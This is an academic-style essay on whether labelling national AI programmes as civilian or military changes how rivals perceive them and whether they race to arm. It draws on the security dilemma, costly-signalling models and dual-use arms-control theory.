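# Civilian and Military Framing of National AI Programmes: Effects on Rival Perceptions and Arms Races

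## Civilian and military framing, and why rivals care

A government that funds artificial intelligence (AI) on a national scale can present the effort as science and industry, as most governments present a telescope or a vaccine institute, or as defence. Its choice may affect what other governments believe and do. At present, the question mainly concerns the United States and China, the two countries at the forefront of the technology.

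Suppose a government builds a very large data centre where a few hundred researchers train general-purpose models. The science ministry could announce it as a programme for new drugs and better weather forecasts, or the defence ministry could announce the same data centre, staff and models. What should an analyst in a rival capital conclude in each case?

The analyst can conclude from the defence announcement that the armed forces want the models and will probably get them. The science announcement supports much less, because a model that helps a hospital with chemistry can also help a weapons laboratory, and a government with military plans has a good reason to prefer the civilian announcement. It is still some evidence, because the ministry in charge decides who may use the machines and what the staff may publish, and an outsider can observe some of that.

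Both versions have advocates in Washington. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The new programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, a proposal from the Washington think tank CSIS, would give the Army a leading part in such an effort. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer Apollo, the civilian Moon programme, as the model because it drew on the whole of society.

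### What framing consists of

Framing is how a state presents a programme. It has five parts: the programme's stated purpose, the name and comparisons the government chooses for it, the agency that runs it, the budget line that funds it, and its degree of secrecy.

The parts of a framing tend to appear together. The term "Manhattan Project" evokes military control and secret towns, and CSIS discusses at length how the Army built those towns and guarded the project's facilities. But the parts can also conflict. The US government has compared its Genesis Mission, a federal programme of AI for science, to both Apollo and the Manhattan Project, as China-US Focus notes. A rival can therefore choose the comparison that confirms its existing suspicions.

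Some parts of a civilian framing are easier to fake than others. A government can rename a programme quickly, but moving its funding from one ministry to another usually takes a vote, and opening its laboratories reveals things that a military programme would need to keep secret. Signalling theorists would call the name cheap talk and say that openness may be a costly signal, an act by which a hostile state would lose more than a peaceful one.

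### The security dilemma

A programme can worry rivals even when its owners mean no harm. The standard explanation is the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978) defined in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* as the problem that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other states' coasts, cut off their trade and isolate their colonies, so it threatened them whatever the British intended.

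Jervis explained the logic with the Stag Hunt, a game that goes back to Rousseau. Hunters who stay at their posts catch a stag together. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. For two states, staying at the post means restraint and chasing the rabbit means arming. Each state most prefers that both hold back, then that it alone arms, then that both arm, and least prefers that it alone holds back. Each will therefore arm if it expects the other to, even though both prefer mutual restraint.

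Jervis only ranks the four outcomes, but suppose, for illustration, that they are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 from best to worst. Let *p* be the probability that the state assigns to its rival holding back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. A civilian label that raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore moves the state from arming to restraint.

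If the worst outcome is worth −8 instead of 1 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91, and the same label makes no difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side most prefers to arm alone, no value of *p* makes restraint the better choice in a single round.

The effect of a civilian label depends heavily on how much a rival state thinks it would lose by wrongly trusting it. Jervis regarded this fear of exploitation as the strongest driver of the security dilemma. His example is the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. The AI debate is split in the same way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report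 that some writers expect the first state with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to be able to take over the world. An official who believes this will not be much reassured when a rival labels its programme civilian.

### Dual use

AI, like the railway, is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military applications. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money without changing their relative positions. Jervis points out that the memorandum left out the fourth case, in which neither builds.

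He also observes that transport works alarm rivals more when they have no commercial value, since only a military reason is left. AI, by contrast, has so many commercial uses that a government can always give a civilian explanation, whether or not it is honest, and this makes the explanation weaker evidence. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) centres on distinguishability, which is how easily outsiders can tell civilian and military uses apart.

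Dual use makes both an AI programme and rivals' reactions to it hard to classify as civilian or military. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department justified the rules by pointing to the Chinese military's use of supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and the Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, later denied any intention to stifle China's economic modernisation. A critic quoted by Kot saw the rules as an open attempt to keep China from becoming an economic peer. The restricted chips had both military and economic uses, so the text of the rules could not settle the disagreement.

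### Is there an AI arms race?

In an arms race, rivals build up their militaries in response to each other. A technology race is a competition to reach a technical capability first, whether or not its main use is military. People often call competition over AI an "arms race" when they mean a technology race, and the choice of term matters because "arms race" is itself a military framing.

The best-known case against the term "arms race" is Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), which argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon like a missile. Scharre then applies a spending test from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, who reserved "arms race" for rivals whose military budgets grow abnormally fast at the same time and because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year in real terms, and growth in an arms race at more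 than 10 per cent, which may reach 20 or 25. Scharre compares this with an estimate that US military spending on AI research in 2020 was $5 billion, or about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1 per cent, and that the real contest was over which armed forces could learn to use the technology.

Others object to the arms race metaphor for different reasons. James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, says that nobody agrees on what to count in AI, unlike with battleships and bombs, and that most of the competition is between companies chasing profit. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, asked what the two countries were racing toward. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, object even to the word "race". They argue that there is no finish line and that a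 leader's discoveries leak. For example, OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had one four months later. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and craft knowledge, which are harder to copy.

Kot, by contrast, accepts that AI fails the spending test but defends "arms race" as a metaphor for competition driven by mutual fear. He answers the objection that AI research crosses borders by arguing that governments shape these cross-border ties, for instance through industrial policy, and can reverse them. The argument for the label is stronger for military AI alone. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to reject the label for AI as a whole but agree that an AI technology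 race could include an arms race in military applications. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think arms-race dynamics are already visible in military AI, as states test AI in current wars and pass on what they learn.

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, which had received $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That is about 3.6 per cent of the Pentagon's total request of $1.5 trillion. The total was 42 per cent above the current year's budget, an increase far above Wallace's threshold.

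These numbers should be discounted somewhat. Task & Purpose reports that the request gathers all the department's unmanned systems under one office, so part of the increase comes from regrouping existing spending, and a drone is not necessarily an AI system. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that most of the group's money depended on reconciliation, a special budget procedure outside the yearly spending bills. DefenseScoop (2026) puts the reconciliation share of the whole request at $350 billion. Without it, the total rises by only about 9 per cent before inflation. Wallace's test also requires two states, each building up because of the other, and an American budget request cannot show that a rival is building up or that either state is responding to the other.

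"Technology race" is the safer term for AI as a whole, but for autonomous weapons the older case for dismissing "arms race" now looks weaker. Their 1 per cent share of spending was a good argument against the term in 2025, but that argument would fail if Congress granted the 2026 request in full.

### From label to counter-response

If framing affects an arms race, it does so through a series of steps, any of which can fail. First, a government labels its programme civilian or military. A rival then forms a belief about the programme's purpose and checks it against other evidence, such as satellite images, purchase orders, budgets or, if allowed, an inspection. The rival may respond by funding its own programme, restricting exports or offering talks, or it may do nothing. Finally, the first government reacts to the rival's response.

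A rival may dismiss a civilian or military label as empty talk. It may also believe the label at first, then return to its earlier view after checking it. The rival's response may also have little to do with the label. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American policy partly to ideas that spread among US officials after the release of ChatGPT. They came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. People who reason this way would want to outrun China whatever Beijing called its programmes.

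A government's confidence in its own good intentions can make an arms race worse. Jervis describes governments that are so sure of their own peacefulness that they assume everyone else can see it, and conclude that a rival that objects must have hostile aims. When the US Senate examined the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the proverb about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. A government that sincerely regards its AI programme as civilian can make the same mistake, taking a rival's alarm as proof of hostility and arming in earnest.

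### Two starting views

Some analysts hold that rivals respond to a programme's capability and ignore whether it is labelled civilian or military. They draw much of their case from Jervis. Even a sincere government cannot bind its successors, so a prudent rival plans for what a later government could do with the same data centres. Neville Chamberlain reasoned this way in January 1939. When Mussolini assured him that Hitler was arming for defence, Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what the further arms were for.

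Others hold that labels shape how threatening a programme looks, and so can start a race or calm one. Much of their case also comes from Jervis. After Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other added arms, which suggests that fear depends on who is arming and what they are thought to want, not on strength alone. Weapons are also often ambiguous. Between the wars, a French foreign minister argued that any weapon could serve attack or defence, and that one could only inquire into the intentions of the country that held it. AI makes this problem worse because, as Rendall and colleagues note, it cannot be counted as easily as planes and missiles. Analysts who cannot measure a capability have to rely on other evidence, and framing is readily available. Arbel and Tokson take this view furthest, arguing that talk of a race can produce one, because each country's hurried investment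 looks aggressive to the other and is then taken as proof that the race was real.

Both views are plausible, and the payoffs in the Stag Hunt suggest that each may hold under different conditions, with labels mattering more when a mistake would do a state less harm. The views differ most on what happens when a programme's label changes but its technology does not. The first predicts that the rival will carry on as before, while the second predicts a reaction. The recent record is some evidence against the second view. American leaders have spoken of an AI race with China for years, in increasingly martial terms, yet in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Beijing may discount the talk, lack the chips to act on it, or be slow to respond.

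## When a civilian label changes a rival's belief and behaviour

A rival learns something from a civilian label only if a hostile government would have been less likely than a peaceful one to use it. If both kinds of government would announce a new data centre as a science project, the announcement doesn't change the rival's beliefs. Political scientists use signalling theory, which they took from economics, to work out which statements and acts are more informative.

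### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is cheap talk if it costs the speaker nothing and a hostile state could make it as easily as a peaceful one. Theorists call a signal costly if sending it would cost a liar something. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that such a signal can be credible even if it costs an honest sender nothing. Admitting foreign inspectors, for example, is a serious loss for a laboratory that designs warheads but only a nuisance for one that designs drugs.

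*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) divides costly signals into two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by making a commitment that they would be penalised for breaking. The usual example is a public promise that voters would punish a leader for breaking, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost. Leaders can also sink costs by spending money up front that they can't recover, for instance by mobilising troops. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind, meaning that none sends a costly signal and then backs down when a rival challenges it.

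Governments can send both kinds of signal about an AI programme. A minister who promises parliament that a national laboratory will never accept defence work ties the government's hands, to the extent that parliament would punish a reversal. A government that puts the laboratory on an open university campus sinks a cost, because it gives up the option of keeping the results secret. Calling the laboratory civilian in a press release does neither. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this theory to AI in 2023 and noted that private companies complicate signalling, because they lead much of the innovation and their motives may differ from those of their home government.

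Tying hands looks like the better option for an honest government, which suffers a penalty only if it breaks its word, whereas a sunk cost falls on honest and dishonest governments alike. But audience costs work best for threats, and a civilian label is an assurance. Voters tend to dislike a leader who threatens and then retreats, but they have less reason to punish one who promises restraint to a foreign adversary and then arms. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs for assurances were weaker than for threats, or absent. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also doubt that American voters would punish a broken promise, particularly if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, goes further and argues that states in practice avoid tying their hands.

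### Reassurance

A civilian label is meant to reassure, which in political science means persuading a rival that the two states' goals are compatible. Mobilising troops has the opposite purpose, since it shows that a state is willing to fight.

Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that for reassurance to work, trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A trustworthy state can then make a gesture that exposes it to some danger, such as cutting its own forces first, and an untrustworthy state will usually not copy it. The gesture must be large enough to deter untrustworthy states from copying it, but small enough that a trustworthy state will dare to make it. Kydd's later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), applies the argument to the Cold War.

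Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model with laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*. They found strong support for the direction of the effects the model predicts, with a caveat about how often players cooperated. The players were not risking their country's survival, so the experiments are better evidence for the model's logic than for how governments will behave.

Yoder has since argued that reassurance is systematically harder than showing resolve. One reason is that strong gestures of reassurance require large sacrifices even from peaceful states. If the United States gave up some military use of AI to reassure Beijing, it would also lose that use against Moscow. Peaceful states therefore tend to send weak signals, which hostile states can easily copy. Another reason is that a rival often cannot tell which issue a friendly gesture is about. A government that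 shares its weather models shows goodwill about weather forecasting, but perhaps not about targeting software.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose a rival thinks that a foreign AI programme is as likely to be peaceful as hostile. Its prior, the probability it gives to "peaceful" before it sees any signal, is then 0.5. Let *a* be the share of peaceful states that would send a given signal and *b* the share of hostile states that would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the new belief as

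prior × *a* / (prior × *a* + (1 − prior) × *b*).

Suppose a rival initially believes there is a 0.5 probability that a state is peaceful. If peaceful states always use a civilian label and hostile states use one 90 per cent of the time, seeing the label raises that belief to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 0.53. Now suppose the state can also accept a burdensome restriction, such as outside inspection, which 90 per cent of peaceful states and 20 per cent of hostile states would accept. Acceptance alone raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. If the rival sees both and treats them as independent evidence, its belief is about 0.83, so the label adds almost nothing.

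The rival must then decide whether to arm. Say that it gets 4 if both sides restrain themselves, 3 if it arms alone, 2 if both arm and 0 if it restrains itself alone. Assume also that peaceful states restrain themselves and hostile ones arm. If *p* is the rival's belief that the programme is peaceful, restraint is worth 4*p* and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better only when *p* is above 2/3. (The threshold was one half in the earlier Stag Hunt example, where being caught unarmed cost less.)

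A rival that starts at 0.5 therefore arms whether or not it sees the civilian label, and holds back if it sees the other government accept the restriction. The result depends on the prior:

| Prior belief in "peaceful" | After a civilian label | After acceptance of the restriction | After refusal of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.32: arm | 0.66: arm | 0.05: arm |
| 0.50 | 0.53: arm | 0.82: restrain | 0.11: arm |
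| 0.65 | 0.67: restrain | 0.89: restrain | 0.19: arm |
| 0.80 | 0.82: restrain | 0.95: restrain | 0.33: arm |

The label alone changes the rival's decision only if the prior lies between about 0.64 and 0.67, where the rival was already almost ready to hold back. The restriction changes it for any prior between about 0.31 and 0.67. A label could have more effect if fewer hostile states used it. For example, a label that every peaceful state uses would raise a rival's belief from 0.4 to 0.6 if only 44 per cent of hostile states used it too. It is hard to imagine so few hostile states using a civilian label for a technology with as many civilian uses as AI.

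The table also shows a risk in offering a test. One peaceful state in ten refuses the restriction, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Its rival's belief that it is peaceful then falls from 0.80 to 0.33, and the rival arms. A harsher restriction increases this risk. If only 40 per cent of peaceful states and 5 per cent of hostile ones would accept it, acceptance raises a rival's belief that a state is peaceful from 0.5 to 0.89, but most peaceful states refuse and look more dangerous than before.

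### Costly signals under a large shift in power

In the example, only 20 per cent of hostile states accept the restriction. That share would be much higher if accepting it helped them gain a decisive advantage later. Yoder argues that hostile rising states in general have good reason to cooperate while they are weak, because open hostility would provoke opposition and slow their rise. American observers had trouble interpreting China's cooperation in the early 2000s because a China with hostile aims would have cooperated too.

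Patell and Guest apply the argument to AI. They ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they describe two problems. One is the power shift problem, in which the gains from exploiting an AI lead may be so large that an aggressive government would accept almost any loss today and wait for those gains. Suppose 80 per cent of hostile states would now accept the restriction, rather than 20 per cent. Acceptance would then raise a belief of 0.5 to only 0.53, no more than the civilian label would.

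The type shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. Formal models of signalling usually assume that a peaceful state stays peaceful, but leaders leave office, and those who remain may want more once they can get it. Suppose the rival sees a 0.82 probability that the programme is peaceful today, but a one-in-five chance that a peaceful government will turn aggressive by the time the technology matures. The probability that the programme will be peaceful at that later date is then about 0.65, just below the threshold, so the rival arms.

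Both problems are smaller if adversaries are unsure that AI could give any country such an advantage. Patell and Guest note that adversaries may also doubt that the United States is on course to gain that advantage, or would want to use it against them. The United States would then have to prove much less, only enough to keep adversaries from taking extreme action.

### When costless talk reduces arming

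The worked example assumed that peaceful states restrain themselves, but in a security dilemma they may arm out of fear. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models this problem and finds that talk alone can sometimes solve it.

In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, each gets 0. Building costs a government *c*, and a government that builds alone also gains *µ*. A government that holds back while the other builds loses *d*. The worked example fits this model with *d* = 4, *c* = 2 and *µ* = 1 once 4 is subtracted from each of its payoffs, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. Each government knows its own cost of building but not the other's. A government whose cost is below *µ* builds whatever it expects the other to do.

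Even a few such governments can set off an arms race. Suppose that *d* is 4, *µ* is only 0.1, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 3. About 3 per cent of governments will then always build. Some others have costs so low that they will build too if there is a 3 per cent chance of facing an armed rival, which brings the share to about 8 per cent. More governments build in response to that larger risk, and the share rises to 13, 21, 30, 43, 59 and 80 per cent, and finally to 100 per cent, although nearly all governments would have preferred mutual restraint.

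Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens whenever their "multiplier condition" holds. If *F*(*c*) is the share of governments with a cost of *c* or less, the condition is that *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost *c*. It holds when costs are evenly distributed, and fails when so few governments have low costs that fear stops spreading.

They then let each government send a costless message, "Dove" or "Hawk", before it decides. The obvious arrangement, in which tough governments say Hawk and mild ones say Dove, does not work. A government that announced its toughness would alarm its rival, so tough governments would say Dove as well. But another arrangement does work. "Very tough" governments, including all those that always build, say Dove. "Normal" governments, which least want to build, also say Dove. Only the "fairly tough" ones in between say Hawk. These are the outcomes:

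| | Very tough (says Dove) | Fairly tough (says Hawk) | Normal (says Dove) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (says Dove) | Both arm | Both arm | Very tough side arms alone |
| Fairly tough (says Hawk) | Both arm | Both restrain | Both arm |
| Normal (says Dove) | Very tough side arms alone | Both arm | Both restrain |

Fairly tough governments say Hawk because they care most about matching what the other side does, and after saying Hawk they always match it. Very tough governments say Dove because this gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed opponent.

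Every government that is certain to arm sends the peaceful message, so the message separates these governments from the rest even less than the civilian label did in the worked example. It still helps, because the nervous governments in the middle don't send it and so identify themselves. Normal governments no longer have to fear that a peaceful message comes from a nervous government, and this stops fear from spreading from one government to the next. Some normal governments still end up unarmed against one that is certain to arm. Baliga and Sjöström show that this is unavoidable in any arrangement where talk alone prevents an arms race that would otherwise be certain.

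The paper gives historical examples of all three kinds of behaviour. Hitler was an insincere dove when he signed the 1935 naval accord, because he did not intend to respect its limit on the German fleet of 35 per cent of the British one. The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere doves when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963. Ronald Reagan took a hawkish line, calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the categories but do not test the model, because leaders are easy to classify once the outcome is known.

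The result holds only if both governments talk and both choose whether to arm. The gain from arming alone must also be small, so that the game is a Stag Hunt for nearly every government. The result therefore does not apply where striking first brings a large advantage. Governments that always arm must also be very rare. In Baliga and Sjöström's equations, with the illustrative numbers above, if one government in 30 always arms, the chance that both sides hold back is zero without talk and about one half with it. With talk, that chance rises to 78 per cent if the share is one in 300, and to 92 per cent if it is one in 3,000. Even then, governments might ignore each other's messages, which is also an equilibrium.

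Few officials in Washington or Beijing would put the chance that the other side is determined to arm as low as one in 30. Officials who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world also see a very large gain from moving first. A civilian label is more likely to help between states that mostly trust each other and fear an accidental race.

Talk can also matter when companies act on it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* shows that leaders who want to cooperate can reveal this just by saying so, if firms under strong competitive pressure make expensive changes because they expect cooperation. For example, AI companies might hire foreign researchers and sign foreign customers because their government promised a civilian programme. If the government later turned the programme to military use, its own companies would lose those investments, so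 the promise would carry some cost.

### Is a military label more informative?

Some peaceful governments run AI projects through their defence ministries, so the worked example goes too far in assuming that peaceful states always use a civilian label. Under that assumption, a rival that saw a military label would be certain that the programme was hostile. Suppose instead that 2 per cent of peaceful states and 10 per cent of hostile states use a military label. A rival that starts with a 0.5 probability that the state is peaceful would then lower it to 0.17 after seeing a military label, but raise it to only 0.52 after seeing a civilian one.

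This difference arises because a rival's possible beliefs after the announcement, weighted by how often each label appears, must average out to its prior belief. Since 94 per cent of programmes in this example have a civilian label, that label can raise the rival's belief only slightly, while the rare military label can lower it a lot. The military label would make a previously restrained rival arm if its prior was between 0.67 and 0.91. The civilian label would make a rival hold back only if its prior was between about 0.65 and 0.67.

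A military label can also provoke a reaction that harms the government using it, which makes the label more credible. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled crises in which a threatened state can find new allies, build arms or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. In these crises, even statements without accompanying action can change a state's view of its adversary's intentions, because a government that knows hostile words may provoke such a response has reason not to use them idly.

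But the argument depends on why governments choose the military label. Yoder contrasts reassurance with coercive bargaining, in which states exaggerate how far their goals conflict to win concessions. A government in a territorial dispute might advertise military AI it barely has. A rival that believed the military label would then overestimate the danger of the programme.

Hostile governments may also avoid the military label so consistently that using it becomes reassuring. Suppose 30 per cent of peaceful states used it openly, but only 10 per cent of hostile states did. The peaceful states might, for example, have threatened borders and see no shame in defence. A rival that saw the label would then raise its estimate of the probability that the state was peaceful from 0.5 to 0.75. Baliga and Sjöström's model has a similar feature. A government that says Hawk shows that it is not the type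 that always arms, and when two governments both say Hawk, neither arms.

Between states that want to avoid provoking each other, a military label is probably more informative than a civilian one, because a hostile government that admits a military purpose risks provoking its rival. This does not hold during a dispute, when both sides are trying to look strong. An informative label may also leave a rival's behaviour unchanged. In the worked example, a rival that starts with a belief of 0.5 is already arming, so a military label confirms its choice.

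### How words make a technology threatening

In the models above, a label is evidence about a programme, and the programme's danger does not depend on the label. Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape what states want and fear, object that the way people talk about a programme helps create the danger. Their main concept here is securitization, presenting something as a threat to survival to justify extraordinary measures.

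*The dual-use security dilemma and the social construction of insecurity* (Lupovici, 2021) applies this idea to dual-use technology. Officials in one country describe an opponent's technology as a danger to win support for measures against the opponent. The opponent's response to those measures then makes the original warning look justified, and insecurity grows on both sides. The rival's officials often start this process. Even if a government carefully labels its own programme as civilian, a rival's politicians can describe it differently at home.

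Van Rythoven's *The Securitization Dilemma* (2019) names the choice those politicians face. Calling a technology a security threat is a powerful way to mobilise support, but it can do unintended harm. Kot explains in a review of this literature that a rival state may "counter-securitize", treating the first state's technology as a threat in turn, which leaves both less secure.

*Security-defence nexus in flux* (2023), a study of technology policy in the Netherlands, argues that designating a technology as dual-use and placing it under export controls can count as securitization. A civilian product may therefore start to look like a security matter before anyone has used it for a weapon. The study also examines which groups want a technology to be treated as a security matter and which want the opposite, because the label affects who can trade in it.

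The constructivist and signalling accounts differ on the effect of repeating a label. In the signalling account, a rival learns nothing from hearing a label again unless circumstances have changed. Constructivists see repetition as part of how words gain meaning. Kot describes research by Bode, Ducci and Lee, who trace the idea of a US-Chinese "tech war" to meaning that built up gradually as people repeated the story, rather than to a deliberate plan.

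The two accounts also differ over who has to believe the label. A Bayesian rival, like an intelligence analyst, asks whether an announcement contains anything new. A legislator seeking votes to fund a domestic AI programme may care only whether a foreign leader's speech is easy to quote. So a military label could increase the rival's spending even if its analysts had known about the programme for years. A civilian label is less useful to a legislator who wants to reassure people, because opponents can dismiss it as a disguise.

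Kot's main criticism is that the constructivist literature does not explain when it makes sense for a state to treat a technology as a threat, or why states react differently to the same material conditions. This is a serious weakness for anyone trying to predict a rival's response, because the theory can explain a strong reaction to a military label as successful securitization and no reaction as failed securitization.

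The accounts are still compatible. Kot cites an argument by Fearon and Alexander Wendt, a leading constructivist, that rational choice and constructivism are not fundamentally opposed, since ideas can shape the interests that a rational state then pursues. In the worked example, talk could change the payoffs as well as the beliefs. Suppose years of talk about a decisive race persuade a rival's public that falling behind would be a catastrophe, so that restraint alone is worth −8 instead of 0. The threshold is then about 0.91, as it was in the Stag Hunt with the same worst payoff, and a rival whose belief starts at 0.5 will arm even after the other government accepts the costly restriction.

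## Whether a rival can tell civilian from military use

A rival can check a civilian label more easily for some technologies than for others. A warship differs from a freighter in size, shape and materials, so foreign intelligence services can usually tell which one a shipyard is building. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and looks the same from outside either way. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) used such differences to explain why states have managed to limit some weapons and failed to limit others.

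### Distinguishability and integration

An arms control agreement must let each side detect cheating by the other without revealing unrelated weak points to inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology, distinguishability and integration, affect how hard this is.

Distinguishability, the ease of telling military use from civilian use, depends on four attributes:

- Physical properties. Warships stand out, but some of the germs that interest both doctors and weapons designers are microscopic.
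- Development path. If the civilian and military versions come from the same equipment and methods, a state can get a long way towards a weapon while claiming a peaceful purpose.
- Doctrine and deployment. In the 1970s the superpowers launched space rockets from open pads but kept missiles in underground silos, so the sites looked different even though the rockets shared much of their technology.
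- Speed of conversion. If turning a civilian product into a weapon takes a long time, outsiders have longer to notice.

Low distinguishability creates a detection problem. States then need better spying or more intrusive inspections to catch violations.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Drones are highly integrated because they are cheap and have many uses in both, while nuclear technology is less integrated because it is expensive and has few uses in either. High integration creates a disclosure problem, because inspectors see more than they need to check compliance. An inspector who visits a commercial drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones may also learn how many military drones it could build in wartime, where other drones are vulnerable, and how the company designs its power systems.

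The two properties combine into four cases:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| High distinguishability | Best prospects for arms control. Long-range rockets since 1970: the superpowers could limit missiles without restricting space launches. | Modest prospects. Warships: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. |
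| Low distinguishability | Modest prospects. Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections, which reveal little about their other forces. | Worst prospects, a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons: the superpowers could not verify a ban from a distance and would not accept inspections. |

### The evidence from 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used in the modern era as a distinct weapon or as a platform for weapons, such as a ship or a rocket. They found 24 and counted five of them twice because those had changed so much over time, which makes 29 episodes. For each episode, they rated distinguishability and integration, then looked at the agreements states reached or failed to reach and whether information problems had shaped those outcomes.

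Rockets are one technology whose civilian and military versions became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space launch facilities, but the space programme and the missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. Washington wanted inspectors at both civilian and military facilities, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known sites, while missiles had moved into hardened silos. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit long-range missiles. Spy satellites had also improved, but a 1971 American intelligence estimate emphasised how the rockets and their launch facilities now differed.

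Satellites changed in the opposite direction. In the 1960s they did only a few jobs, and American analysts could generally work out what a Soviet satellite was for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 therefore banned strategic weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. In the 1970s new spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it, and could have sabotaged it the same way. Armed forces and businesses also came to rely on satellites for many more tasks. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much.

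Poor relations don't fully explain those failures, because the same two governments signed a missile agreement in 1979 and another in 1987 that included highly intrusive inspections. This is probably the best evidence in the study, since it compares different technologies between the same rivals.

Vaynman and Volpe found strong support for their theory in 23 episodes and moderate support in one. The moderate case is biological technology since 1953, where states agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention but without a means of verification. The other five episodes are neutral. In two, early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, states had other reasons to avoid arms control. In the other three, airships, railcars and torpedoes, the victors of a war imposed limits on the losers.

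The theory's record of no failures is weaker evidence than it looks. The theory predicts "modest prospects" for two of the four cases, and either success or failure fits that prediction. The study counts both the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the successful Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as strong support, although they are in the same cell of the table. It also counts motor vehicles as strong support for the dead zone, but it lists no attempt to limit them, so states may not have wanted limits.

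Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. An inspector would need to see an AI system's inner workings to learn whether its purpose was military. Governments would refuse, because the same algorithms could reveal much about their other weapons and their companies' products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to limit how they use AI than what they build. But a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

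This forecast goes beyond their data, which leave out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity. AI is largely of that kind. States have never agreed to limit such technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe note that states had little to gain from doing so. If governments came to fear their own advanced AI as well as their rivals', they would have a reason to seek limits that they never had with electricity.

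### From arms control to threat perception

A state can be unworried by a technology that it has no way of inspecting, so a theory of arms control does not by itself explain when states fear each other's technology. We also need to know how a rival responds when it cannot tell civilian from military use. Kot argues that an insecure state may assume the worst and treat its neighbour's dual-use technology as military.

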